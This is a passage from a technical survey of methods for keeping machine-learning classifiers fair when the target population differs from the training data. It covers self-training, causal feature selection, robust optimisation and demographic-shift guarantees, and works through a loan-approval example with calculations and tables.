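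Work on tabular data is closer to the lender's problem. He and Shi (2026), in *Prior-Free Tabular Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate how label frequencies have changed and align the features of target cases that resemble the source with the features of those that don't. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models that are pretrained on many tables and learn a new task from labelled examples supplied as context. Its method protects against changes in the proportions of hidden subpopulations without using group labels. The paper also describes two fairness methods for such models. One builds causal fairness into pretraining on synthetic data, and the other chooses context examples that balance the groups or make group membership hard to predict.

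Asiaee and Aryan, who assume a change in label frequency, use their target estimates to adjust each group's acceptance threshold after training.

Other researchers look for a better sign of reliability than low entropy. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) choose which target images to learn from by checking how predictions change when an image is altered in ways that preserve its meaning and in ways that change it. Fairness researchers had already used consistency under harmless alterations to transfer labels from source to target.

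### Spreading labels through altered copies

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses self-training, in which a model's own confident predictions serve as labels for unlabelled data. The training data consist of labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples with features and group membership. The paper is motivated by cases where support overlap fails, for example because the target hospital uses imaging equipment that the source hospital doesn't have.

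The theory divides cases into four cells by label and group, and assumes that the features determine the cell exactly. It also assumes that each cell is well connected, meaning that any set of cases within it with probability up to $\alpha$ has a neighbourhood that is at least $c$ times as large or covers the whole cell. Two cases are neighbours if permitted alterations, such as rotating or brightening a photograph, can make them nearly identical. Under these assumptions, correct labels can spread from source to target through chains of neighbours.

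Training starts with a teacher, a classifier whose error is at most $\alpha<1/3$ in every cell and differs by at most $\gamma$ between cells. A student may disagree with the teacher on at most a share $\mu$ of each cell, where $\mu$ is no larger than the teacher's smallest cell error. Subject to that limit, training minimises the student's worst inconsistency $R_{\max}$, the largest share of any cell for which an alteration can change the prediction. If $c$ is greater than 3 and no larger than $1/\alpha$, the equalised odds gap is at most

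$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,(\gamma+\mu+c\,R_{\max}).$$

For example, suppose the teacher's error is between 5% and 10% in every cell, so that $\gamma=\mu=0.05$, and suppose $c=10$ and $R_{\max}=0.01$. The gap on an equal mixture of source and target is then at most 0.044. If the student is exactly fair on the source, its gap on the target can be twice as large, up to 0.089.

A developer doesn't have a teacher that is fair on the target, so An and colleagues use the model from the previous pass through the data and update it after each pass. The training loss has three parts:

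1. An ordinary classification loss on the source labels.
2. An adversarial fairness loss on the source, which makes the group hard to recover from the representation.
3. A consistency loss on unlabelled source and target cases. If the teacher is confident about a lightly altered image, its prediction becomes the label for a strongly altered copy.

The third part contains the new idea. Standard self-training averages the consistency loss over all cases, so a cell with few confident predictions has little influence. An and colleagues average the loss within each cell, then weight each cell inversely to its number of confident predictions. Since they lack target labels, they assign cases to cells by the known group and the teacher's predicted label. If the teacher makes more mistakes in one group, the method balances some cells that contain misassigned cases.

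In the main experiment, the model predicts gender from face photographs, with race as the group attribute. The source dataset is UTKFace and the target is FairFace. The table gives averages over five runs, and the gap is also averaged over the two labels.

| Training | Target accuracy (%) | Equalised odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair on source only | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| With adversarial matching of source and target | 74.3 | 8.3 |
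| With standard self-training | 83.9 | 9.3 |
| With balanced self-training | 85.5 | 5.7 |

Self-training provided most of the accuracy and balancing most of the fairness. With equal weights for all four cells, the gap was 7.7. When the only alterations were cropping and flipping, accuracy fell to 77.3%, but the gap was 4.3, still smaller than the 6.6 with standard self-training.

An and colleagues also report the variance of accuracy across the four cells, which is high when a classifier gives everyone the same decision. In the main experiment, balancing reduced this variance by about two thirds compared with standard self-training.

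The results were more mixed in a second version of the experiment, which had fewer source photographs (5,000), more target photographs (about 53,000) and a different division by race. Balancing again made accuracy much more even across the cells, but the equalised odds gap was 7.0 points, larger than the 6.6 for standard self-training and the 6.1 for a model with no adaptation or fairness correction. With another source fairness method, balancing increased the gap from 5.3 to 7.3.

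An and colleagues also used labelled target validation data, which a real developer would lack, to choose the best version of each adapted model, scoring each version by its accuracy minus its equalised odds gap. They did this for all the adaptation methods, so comparisons among them remain informative, but the reported performance is probably optimistic for a target without labels. Their target sample in the main experiment, about 25,000 photographs, was also hundreds of times larger than that of Havaldar and colleagues.

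For tabular data, the hard part is finding alterations that leave the label unchanged. In a test on US census data, An and colleagues trained an income classifier in California and adapted it to other states. They randomly changed features such as place of birth and shifted age slightly, assuming neither change would affect income much. Fairness between men and women improved in most states, and accuracy rose slightly. A lender would find it harder to satisfy the theory's assumptions. In the loan example, a low saver who will repay and one who will default have identical features, so features don't determine the cell. Savings are also the only feature to alter, and changing them from low to high raises the chance of repaying from 0.2 to 0.8.

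## Choosing features whose relation to the label stays stable

The training methods described so far all use the target's features, so they can't help a lender with no applications from the new region. Singh and colleagues' approach works with or without unlabelled target data. The developer draws a causal diagram of what may differ between populations, keeps only the features whose relation to the label those differences don't change, and trains an ordinary fair classifier on them with source data.

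### Marking what may change

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Singh and colleagues describe both populations in one graph by adding a context variable $C$, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. An arrow from $C$ to a variable means that the variable may depend on its causes differently in the two populations; otherwise the dependence is the same in both. The developer has to specify where a change may occur, but not how large it may be.

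The paper's example is a classifier that predicts who has flu, so that clinics can allocate scarce tests and consultations. The group attribute $A$ is age group (adult or child), and the other features are exposure to the virus, $R$, and body temperature, $T$. Age and exposure affect the chance of flu, while flu and age affect temperature. Sites differ in their mix of ages and in whether clinicians measure temperature or patients report it themselves, so the graph has arrows from $C$ to $A$ and from $C$ to $T$.

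Fever helps predict flu, but the relation between the two can differ between sites. Suppose that 10% of people have flu at each of two sites. At the first, clinicians record a fever in 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it, so someone with a recorded fever has flu with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.09)=0.47$. At the second, patients report their own symptoms, and 60% of people with flu and 20% of people without it report a fever, so the probability is $0.06/(0.06+0.18)=0.25$. A classifier trained on the clinicians' records would overestimate the probability of flu in patients who report a fever.

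The graph shows this problem without any numbers. A set of features $S$ separates $C$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. There are two ways to block a path:

- $S$ includes a variable on the path where the path's arrows don't both point inwards.
- The path has a variable where both arrows do point inwards, and $S$ includes neither that variable nor anything it affects.

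Including age blocks the path $C\to A\to Y$. Including temperature would open the path $C\to T\leftarrow Y$, because what a fever indicates about $Y$ depends on the site. The classifier should therefore use age, with or without exposure, but not temperature.

### The two assumptions

The accuracy assumption is that the chosen features separate the label from the context:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid S.$$

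In words, people with the same values of $S$ have the same chance of the good outcome in both populations. Covariate shift is the special case in which $S$ contains every feature and the group attribute. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing features this way to predict accurately in new populations, but they did not consider fairness.

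The fairness assumption depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Condition on $S$ | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $S \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid A$ | Distribution of $S$ in each group |
| Equalised odds | $S \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid Y,A$ | Distribution of $S$ in each combination of label and group |
| Equal true positive rates | $S \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid Y=1,A$ | Distribution of $S$ among people with the good outcome in each group |
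| Equal true negative rates | $S \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid Y=0,A$ | Distribution of $S$ among people with the bad outcome in each group |

The classifier's decisions depend only on $S$. If repayers in group 1 have the same distribution of $S$ in both populations, the classifier accepts the same share of them in both. The gap the developer measures on the source is then also the gap on the target.

The accuracy assumption alone isn't enough for this. Singh and colleagues show this with a feature $X$ that averages 0 in group 0 in both populations, but in group 1 averages 1 in the source and $1+\gamma$ in the target. The outcome depends on $X$ and $A$ in the same way in both populations. A linear prediction $\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2A$ has a demographic parity gap of $|\beta_1+\beta_2|$ in the source and $|\beta_1(1+\gamma)+\beta_2|$ in the target. With $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=-1$, the gap is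 zero in the source and $|\gamma|$ in the target, and $\gamma$ can't be estimated from source data.

### Training with and without target data

If both assumptions hold and unlabelled target data are available, the developer can find the most accurate fair classifier for the target among those that use $S$. To do this, the developer minimises the source error with each case weighted by $P_{\text{target}}(S)/P_{\text{source}}(S)$, and applies the fairness constraint to the unweighted source. Singh and colleagues call this solution exact, which it is if the developer knows the true weights and source distribution, but estimating them from finite samples introduces error.

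Without target data, the developer has no weights and trains the most accurate fair classifier on the source using $S$. Singh and colleagues prove that this classifier has the smallest worst-case error of all fair classifiers over the targets that satisfy the two assumptions. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, but not equalised odds. Its proof uses the fact that, for those three criteria, the best fair classifier accepts people whose chance of the good outcome exceeds their group's threshold.

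The proof takes any rival classifier, which may use all the features, and constructs a target in which the features outside $S$ are pure noise. On that target, the rival can't do better than a fair classifier that uses only $S$, so its worst-case error is at least as large as the proposed classifier's error on the source. This completes the argument only if the proposed classifier does no worse on other targets than on the source, which isn't guaranteed when the group proportions can change.

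For example, suppose each group has the same savings in the source as in the loan example's target, but group 1 makes up only a tenth of source applicants. Of the two repairs described earlier, accepting some of group 1's low savers gives error rates of 20% in group 0 and 49% in group 1, while rejecting some of group 0's high savers gives 31% and 20%. The average error on the source is 23% with the extra acceptances and 30% with the extra rejections, so training on the source produces the classifier with extra acceptances. In a target made up almost entirely of group 1, that classifier has an error rate of about 49%, while the classifier with extra rejections has an error rate of at most 31% in any mix of the groups.

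The theorem also requires every repayment probability between 0 and 1 to occur, but this example has only 0.2 and 0.8. Spreading a few applicants over the whole range would barely change the errors, so the problem would remain. The theorem is correct if the group proportions are fixed. Source training minimises the average error for the source's mix of groups, so if that mix can change, a developer who wants worst-case protection should instead minimise the larger of the two groups' errors.

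### Only the mix of groups can change

The two assumptions together allow very little change in the chosen features. Suppose that $S$ includes the group attribute and that all the probabilities involved are positive. Write $s$ for the values of the other chosen features. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s\mid a)=\frac{P(s\mid Y=1,a)\,P(Y=1\mid a)}{P(Y=1\mid s,a)}\;\propto\;\frac{P(s\mid Y=1,a)}{P(Y=1\mid s,a)}.$$

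For equalised odds or equal true positive rates, the fairness assumption fixes the numerator on the right-hand side, and the accuracy assumption fixes the denominator. Since $P(s\mid a)$ must sum to 1 over all values of $s$, it is fixed too, and so is the group's overall rate of good outcomes. The same argument with $Y=0$ covers equal true negative rates. For demographic parity, the fairness assumption fixes $P(s\mid a)$ directly.

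Within each group, then, the chosen features and the label have the same joint distribution in both populations, though the sizes of the groups can differ. The features the developer drops may change in any way, as temperature does in the flu example.

This also simplifies the weights. When $S$ includes the group, $P_{\text{target}}(S)/P_{\text{source}}(S)$ reduces to $P_{\text{target}}(a)/P_{\text{source}}(a)$, a single number for each group. A developer who knows each group's share of the target population, perhaps from a census, needs no individual records from that population.

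If $S$ leaves out the group, slightly more can change. When repayers' features have the same distribution in both groups, and defaulters' features do too, the groups' repayment rates can move in opposite directions as long as the overall rate stays the same.

### Why the loan example fails the test

In the loan example, the context changes savings within group 1, and savings affect repayment. If $S$ consists of savings and group, the accuracy assumption holds, because this is covariate shift. The fairness assumption fails for every criterion, because the share of high savers falls from 50% to 20% in group 1 as a whole, from 80% to 50% among its repayers, and from 20% to 6% among its defaulters.

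Dropping the group attribute doesn't help, since savings still shift. If the lender drops savings and keeps the group attribute, the fairness assumption holds trivially, but the accuracy assumption fails because group 1's repayment rate falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Dropping both also fails because the overall repayment rate falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

Suppose the lender has unlabelled applications and uses savings and group anyway. It weights the error but checks fairness on the unweighted source data, where the original rule has no gap in true positive rates between groups. That rule also has the lowest weighted error, so training returns it unchanged, and the gap in the target is still 0.3.

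Weighting the fairness constraint as well fixes this problem under the conditions given earlier for importance weighting. The lender then needs target data that include group membership but doesn't need the fairness assumption, so the assumption is useful mainly when such data don't exist.

Singh and colleagues point out that testing most of these assumptions requires labelled target data. The exception is the fairness assumption for demographic parity, which doesn't involve the label. Unlabelled data can still disprove the others in combination. If $S$ includes the group, the accuracy and fairness assumptions together imply that $P(s\mid a)$ is the same in both populations, and the lender's applications show that it isn't. Matching distributions wouldn't prove that the assumptions hold, because repayment behaviour could still have changed.

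### The search for a feature set

Given a causal graph, labelled source data and a fairness criterion, the algorithm works as follows.

1. For every subset of the features and group attribute, train a classifier on the source without a fairness constraint and record its error on validation data.
2. Sort the subsets from the lowest error to the highest.
3. Go down the list, using the graph to check whether each subset satisfies both assumptions, and stop at the first that does.
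4. Train a fair classifier on the source with that subset. If no subset passes, return no solution.

Twenty features have more than a million subsets. Singh and colleagues suggest first removing features that predict poorly, or starting with the direct causes of the label and removing some until the fairness assumption holds. Checking the graph before training would also save work, because the check needs no data. The ranking ignores the fairness constraint, so the first subset to pass may not be the most accurate under it.

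If the graph has an arrow from $C$ to $Y$, no subset of features can satisfy the accuracy assumption, and the method returns no solution. Singh and colleagues recommend leaving out an arrow only when there is good evidence that the influence doesn't exist. A developer who is unsure will therefore more often get no solution, rather than a classifier that only seems fair. The developer could instead use the subset with the lowest source error, but this has no guarantee on the target.

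Equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates require more causal knowledge. The developer has to draw a graph for only the people with the relevant outcome, such as those who repay, because the fairness assumption concerns only them.

Singh and colleagues also adapt the search to a form of counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same if a person's group, and everything the group affects, were changed. The classifier may then use only features that the group doesn't affect. No set works in the flu example, because every separating set includes age, which is the group attribute.

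Two kinds of shift qualify. In the first, the context affects the label only by changing the mix of groups. In the second, the context changes variables that don't cause the label, and the developer can drop those variables. In a credit-scoring example, the share of women among applicants changes, but the distribution of women's savings stays the same. In a sepsis example, hospitals also differ in how they treat patients, which affects a blood-clotting test, so the classifier leaves it out.

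### Results under artificial shifts

For the flu example, Singh and colleagues simulated 50 pairs of source and target data sets with 2,000 cases each. The strongest shift raised the disadvantaged group's share from about 50% to 94% and made temperature readings much noisier. A classifier that used all the features lost accuracy as the shift grew. Dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but made the classifier less fair, and adding an equalised odds constraint restored fairness with little loss of accuracy. Results were similar for demographic parity.

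When the shift was small, the method was still fair but less accurate than it could have been, because it excluded temperature to protect against larger shifts even though temperature still predicted flu well in those targets. The simulation satisfied both assumptions by design, so it shows how the method behaves when they hold but doesn't show how often they hold.

Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They used 24,852 admissions, in 21% of which the patient developed the condition, and measured fairness between the sexes. They put two thirds of the admissions in the source and one third in the target. To create two shifts, they randomly removed women from the source until their share fell from 40% to 25%, and deleted the results of a predictive blood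 urea nitrogen test from half of the target admissions.

The table gives the median of 50 runs. The equalised odds violation is the largest difference, among patients with the same label, between one sex's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a classifier ranks patients with the condition above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.21.

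| Features | Fairness constraint | Equalised odds violation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.0404 | 0.626 |
| All | Yes | 0.0193 | 0.620 |
| Without urea nitrogen | No | 0.0370 | 0.651 |
| Without urea nitrogen | Yes | 0.0193 | 0.645 |

Among classifiers without the blood test, the fairness constraint reduced the violation by 47% and AUPRC by only 0.8%. It worked equally well for classifiers with the test, so dropping the test improved AUPRC but not fairness. This is expected, because the deletions were random and affected both sexes alike. Data from a hospital that ordered the test less often for women would have been a harder trial.

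The deletions also complicate the AUPRC comparison. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they filled the gaps with the average test result, so the comparison partly reflects this crude treatment of missing data.

The graph for this study combines sex, age and race in a single node with an arrow from the context. The fairness assumption nevertheless holds in the experiment, because removing women at random didn't change the distribution of age or race within each sex. The assumption would fail in a real hospital if its female patients were older and the classifier used age.

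### Real populations and learned graphs

Schrouff and colleagues studied a natural shift in the same database, from 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units (the source) to 10,442 in cardiac units (the target). Their model predicted which patients would stay more than three days. Their tests found no direct effect of the type of unit on length of stay, but the patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments, and no feature satisfied both assumptions.

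When Schrouff and colleagues used the source without such a check to equalise the model's odds between age groups, the gap nearly disappeared in the source but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the target. They also worked through simple graphs for several kinds of shift. The selection kept clinical features only when nothing but the mix of groups changed, which agrees with the calculation above. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) likewise concludes that these strong assumptions limit the use of such methods in practice.

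Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, who co-developed the feature-selection method, later inferred a causal graph from data instead of drawing it themselves. Their study, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (2022), covered 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals. They used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from patterns of independence and allows for unrecorded common causes. In the resulting graph, race directly affected nine of the recorded features, and four of those also varied between hospitals. They concluded that the distribution of clinical features within racial groups differs between hospitals. The fairness assumption rules out such differences for any feature the classifier uses. They used the graph to explain the shifts, not to choose features for a fair classifier.

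Magliacane and colleagues' method for accurate prediction also needs no prior knowledge of the graph. For fairness, *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) reports several methods that require knowing only part of the graph.

Data often don't determine a single graph. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied three discovery algorithms to US census data and found that they frequently did not determine the direction of some arrows. This needn't affect the choice of features if the developer learns the graph from several populations with $C$ as one of the variables. The graphs that remain possible all imply the same independences, so the developer would choose the same features from any of them.

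The direction of an arrow can matter a great deal if the developer learns the graph from one population and adds the arrows from $C$ by hand. Suppose the data show a link between temperature and flu but not its direction. If temperature affected flu, the path would be $C\to T\to Y$, and including temperature would block it. If flu affects temperature, the path is $C\to T\leftarrow Y$, and including temperature opens it. We know the direction here from medicine, but it is less obvious for many features in a loan application.

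*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) searches several source populations for features with a stable relation to the label, so it does not need the graph. It also requires the average squares of the chosen features to be the same in every source, so it too excludes many features whose distribution shifts.

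## Training for a stated range of possible targets

The lender's only useful feature, savings, is also the one that shifts, so the lender can't get a guarantee through its choice of features. If it also has no applications from the new region, it can look for a rule that stays fair across a stated range of possible target populations, called an ambiguity set.

Suppose the set contains every region in which between 20% and 80% of group 1 are high savers. Distributionally robust optimisation means training against the worst distribution in such a set. As *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains, developers often centre the set on the source data, and they can build any information about the target into it. For a set $U$ and a fairness limit $\varepsilon$, the problem is

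$$\min_h\;\max_{Q\in U}\,\text{error}_Q(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{Q\in U}\,\text{gap}_Q(h)\le\varepsilon.$$

The target population with the largest error may not be the one with the largest fairness gap, so training has to account for both. Rezaei and colleagues also train against a worst case, but their adversary chooses labels for applicants whose data the lender already has. Here the lender has no data on the applicants.

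### The price of not knowing

As before, the two groups are equal in size, 50% of group 0 are high savers, and the repayment probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The rule may not use group membership, and the groups' true positive rates may differ by at most 0.1. The lender accepts high savers with probability $p$ and low savers with probability $q$, where $p\ge q$.

If a share $h$ of a group are high savers, the rule that accepts only them has a true positive rate of $4h/(1+3h)$, as before. With probabilities $p$ and $q$, the rate is

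$$q+\frac{4h}{1+3h}\,(p-q).$$

The fraction is 0.8 in group 0 and ranges from 0.5 at $h=0.2$ to 0.94 at $h=0.8$ in group 1. The gap is largest at $h=0.2$, where it is $0.3(p-q)$, so $p-q$ can't exceed 1/3.

The lender makes the right decision about a high saver with probability $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$, and about a low saver with probability $0.8-0.6q$. One possible target has 50% high savers in both groups. Accuracy there is

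$$0.5(0.2+0.6p)+0.5(0.8-0.6q)=0.5+0.3(p-q)\le0.6,$$

so no permitted rule can guarantee more than 60%. Accepting high savers with probability 2/3 and low savers with probability 1/3 achieves this. It gives the right decision 60% of the time for both kinds of applicant, so its accuracy is 60% whatever the target.

If the lender knew that the share was 40%, it could accept only high savers, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.73 and an accuracy of 80%. Not knowing the share lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, because it turns away a third of the high savers and lends to a third of the low savers in a region where the simple rule would have met the limit.

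How much a lender loses by not knowing the target population depends on what that population actually is. In a region where 20% of group 1 are high savers, a fully informed lender could reach at most 66%, by accepting a third of the high savers and nobody else. This is 6 points more than the lender reaches without that information. The loss also depends on the width of the range.

| Possible share of high savers in group 1 | Largest permitted $p-q$ | Guaranteed accuracy |
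|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1 | 80% |
| 30% to 70% | 0.59 | 68% |
| 20% to 80% | 0.33 | 60% |
| 10% to 90% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0 to 100% | 0.125 | 54% |

Training for any range between 37% and 69% requires no sacrifice. If the rule could use group membership, the lender could guarantee at least 68% for the range from 20% to 80%. It would keep the simple rule for group 0 and accept 93% of high savers and 47% of low savers in group 1.

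With no tolerance, $p$ would have to equal $q$, and the rule would not use savings. Asiaee and Aryan prove a similar result for changes in label frequency. Except in degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of repayment rates.

### How much unfairness a bounded shift can add

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, take a fixed classifier and calculate how unfair it could become. For demographic parity under covariate shift, they measure the shift in group $a$ by the within-group variance of the density ratio $w_a(x)=P_{\text{target}}(x\mid a)/P_{\text{source}}(x\mid a)$.

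Their bound takes a few lines to derive. Let $c(x,a)$ be the probability that the classifier accepts a person, and $\beta_a$ the group's acceptance rate in the source. Because $w_a$ averages 1 over the source, the change in the acceptance rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[(w_a-1)(c-\beta_a)\mid a\bigr].$$

This is a covariance, so it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of $c$ is at most $\beta_a(1-\beta_a)$, since $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the changes in both groups gives

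$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}}\le\text{gap}_{\text{source}}+\sum_a\sqrt{\beta_a(1-\beta_a)\,\text{Var}_{\text{source}}(w_a)}.$$

In the loan example, the weights in group 1 are 0.4 and 1.6, with a variance of 0.36. The original rule accepts half of the group, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.36}=0.3$, which equals the acceptance gap in the target. If group 0 could shift as much, the bound would be 0.6, and a region with 80% high savers in group 0 and 20% in group 1 would reach it. The bound is largest for rules that accept about half of a group. For a rule that accepts 5%, the same variance adds at most 0.13 per group.

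For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest true positive rate each group could have, then take the largest possible gap between the groups. Group 1's rate under the original rule could be from 0.5 to 0.94 and group 0's is 0.8, so the gap is at most 0.3.

Stating these bounds requires only the classifier's behaviour on the source and a limit on the shift, although measuring the variance of $w_a$ for a real region would require applications from that region. Chen and colleagues assume this limit is known, and they contrast their approach with those of Coston, Rezaei and their colleagues, which use unlabelled target data. They also compared their bounds with changes in US census data between 2014 and 2018. They found that they could estimate bounds in practice even when the simplifying assumptions held only approximately, but a developer in 2014 would still have had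 to guess the size of the shift.

### Every reweighting of the training sample

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) train a classifier using an ambiguity set that contains every reweighting of the training sample, with weights $w_i\ge0$ that add up to 1. The classifier must minimize its worst-case loss while keeping its fairness gap within $\varepsilon$ for every reweighting in the set.

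The set goes beyond covariate shift, because each weight belongs to a person with a known outcome. The adversary can give more weight to high savers who defaulted than to high savers who repaid, which changes $P(Y\mid X,A)$. But it can't add a kind of applicant that the sample lacks.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. The adversary can put all of group 0's weight on one person and all of group 1's on another, so the acceptance probabilities of any two people from different groups can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. It can also put all the weight on high savers who defaulted, or on high savers who repaid. In the loan example, the best protection against both is to toss a single coin and accept either everybody or nobody, which gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

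The algorithm consists of two nested games.

1. In the outer game, the adversary raises the weights of people whom the current classifier gets wrong. The learner answers with a classifier that is accurate under those weights and fair under all weights.
2. To find that classifier, the learner plays an inner game against an adversary that searches for the weights with the largest fairness gap. This search is a linear programme once the total weight of each group is fixed, so the algorithm tries a grid of totals.
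3. The learner then retrains with an extra cost for decisions that contribute to the gap, and the inner game continues.
4. The final classifier picks one of the outer game's classifiers at random for each decision.

After $T$ outer rounds, the worst-case loss is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the best possible, plus any error from the inner game. Mandal and colleagues used at most 2,000 outer rounds, which makes the first term 0.03. The inner game's guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Their training sets had about 1,300 people, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ would require 130,000 rounds times some constant, but they ran the inner game for only 5 or 10. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the classifiers they trained. As printed, it also states that the trained classifier is nearly as accurate as the best classifier of any kind. This must be a mistake for the best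 *fair* classifier, because the coin-toss example would otherwise contradict it.

The experiments used a much smaller set, in which each person's weight could change by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ and the groups kept their total weights. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the shift and no longer the gap. Mandal and colleagues compared their classifier with three standard fair methods on four data sets of about 2,000 people each. As $\varepsilon$ grew, their classifier's fairness gap grew more slowly than the others' on most of the data sets. However, its accuracy on unweighted test data dropped by up to 5 to 10%.

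This test favours classifiers that treat everyone nearly alike. If a deterministic classifier accepts a share $\beta$ of each group, the adversary can move the two groups' acceptance rates in opposite directions by $\varepsilon\min(\beta,1-\beta)$ each, which creates a parity gap of twice that amount. A classifier can reduce this gap only by accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one, or by randomising, so meeting the goal requires some loss of accuracy.

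In theory, this set contains every reweighting, so nobody sets its size. In their tests, Mandal and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ without tying it to any real shift. To cover the lender's new region, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 0.6. They also show that small changes can matter. On COMPAS, one standard fair method had a parity gap of at most 0.02 in the training data but at least 0.2 in a reweighted version, although each feature's distribution on its own looked almost the same.

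### Group proportions known exactly or only within limits

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, consider a much smaller set, in which only the proportions of demographic groups change. Their method, Shifty, has one version for a developer who knows the new proportions and another for a developer who knows only an interval for each. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* describes the procedure:

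1. Split the source data into two blocks and train a fair candidate on the first.
2. On the second block, calculate an upper limit on the candidate's unfairness in the target that holds with high confidence. With known proportions, use those proportions. With intervals, use the worst proportions they allow.
3. If the upper limit meets the fairness requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise, return no model.

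A change in the proportions of groups 0 and 1 alone can't alter a fixed rule's fairness between them, so Shifty matters when the proportions of other groups change too, such as age bands within each sex. In the loan example, the lender could treat the four combinations of savings and group as the demographic groups.

Applying both versions to the same candidate shows the effect of what the lender knows about the target population. The candidate here is the rule that accepts only high savers. If the lender knows that 40% of group 1 are high savers, the true gap is 0.073, and the candidate passes once the second block is large enough to bring the upper limit below 0.1. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 source applicants from each group. If the lender knows only that the share is between 20% and 80%, the worst gap is 0.3, and the candidate fails however large the block is.

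The lender would then need a more cautious candidate. The rule with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has a worst gap of exactly 0.1, so sampling error would usually make it fail too. Probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 lower the worst gap to 0.075, which leaves some margin, but they also reduce accuracy to 57.5%.

The original claim for Shifty is that it gives its guarantees without loss of performance if there is enough training data, according to a reproduction study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. This can be true only if some model is both accurate and fair across the whole set of possible targets. More source data reduce the sampling error but don't narrow the interval, so the 20-point loss in the loan example would remain.

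Even exact knowledge of the target distribution helps less when the developer uses it only to select a model. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact test distribution and let it choose among models trained on the original data. Shifty improved fairness, but a method that adjusted the training data before training a new model was fairer, with similar or higher accuracy.

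Here the size of the set can at least be based on evidence. A census may give the proportion of people in each age band or ethnic group in a region where the lender has no applicants, though loan applicants may differ from the general population. A census does not show whether features are distributed within each group as they were in the training data.

### Stability as the mix of groups changes

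Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use the same kind of shift to redefine fairness. If a classifier accepts a share $r_0$ of group 0 and $r_1$ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall acceptance rate is

$$\Phi(\pi)=r_0+\pi(r_1-r_0).$$

The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap. In the paper's example, a model accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its overall acceptance rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. A classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate doesn't depend on $\pi$. The same holds for equal opportunity if $\pi$ is group 1's share of the people with the good outcome and $\Phi$ is the overall true positive rate.

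Taturyan and colleagues also want the rate to stay near a chosen level $t$. They draw a number of possible values of $\pi$ from a range, train a classifier on source data reweighted to each value, and combine the classifiers in a weighted average. The weights minimise the average of the classifiers' losses, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(\Phi(\pi)-t)^2\bigr]\le\delta.$$

Apart from sampling error, this limits the parity gap to $\sqrt\delta$ divided by the standard deviation of $\pi$. It also limits the distance between $\Phi(\pi)$ and $t$ for every $\pi$ in the range at once. The limits can be loose. If $\pi$ is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, its standard deviation is 0.23, so $\delta=0.01$ permits a parity gap of 0.43. To keep the gap below 0.1, $\delta$ must be about 0.0005.

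On the Adult and COMPAS data, the method kept the overall rate closer to $t$ than its competitors did. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than they did on COMPAS, about as well on Adult for equal opportunity, and worse on Adult for demographic parity. A variant that instead trained against the worst case gave everyone the same prediction at its fairest setting on COMPAS with demographic parity.

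Taturyan and colleagues also trained an income classifier in California and tested it in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Its rate of positive predictions again stayed closest to $t$ but still varied with the share of white residents. They attribute this variation to differences between states beyond the mix of groups. The lender has the same problem because the new region differs in savings within group 1, which puts it outside this set for any range of $\pi$.

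The range of $\pi$ is a design choice. The paper recommends a wide range because, for a fixed $\delta$, a larger spread of $\pi$ strengthens the constraint by forcing a smaller parity gap. This reason does not depend on which mixes of groups are likely.

### Moving people's features a limited distance

The audits in *From Fragile to Certified* consider targets within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the source. In the simplest case, these are all the distributions one can produce from the source by moving people's features by at most $\delta$ on average. Unlike reweighted versions of the source, these targets can include people whose features don't occur in the source.

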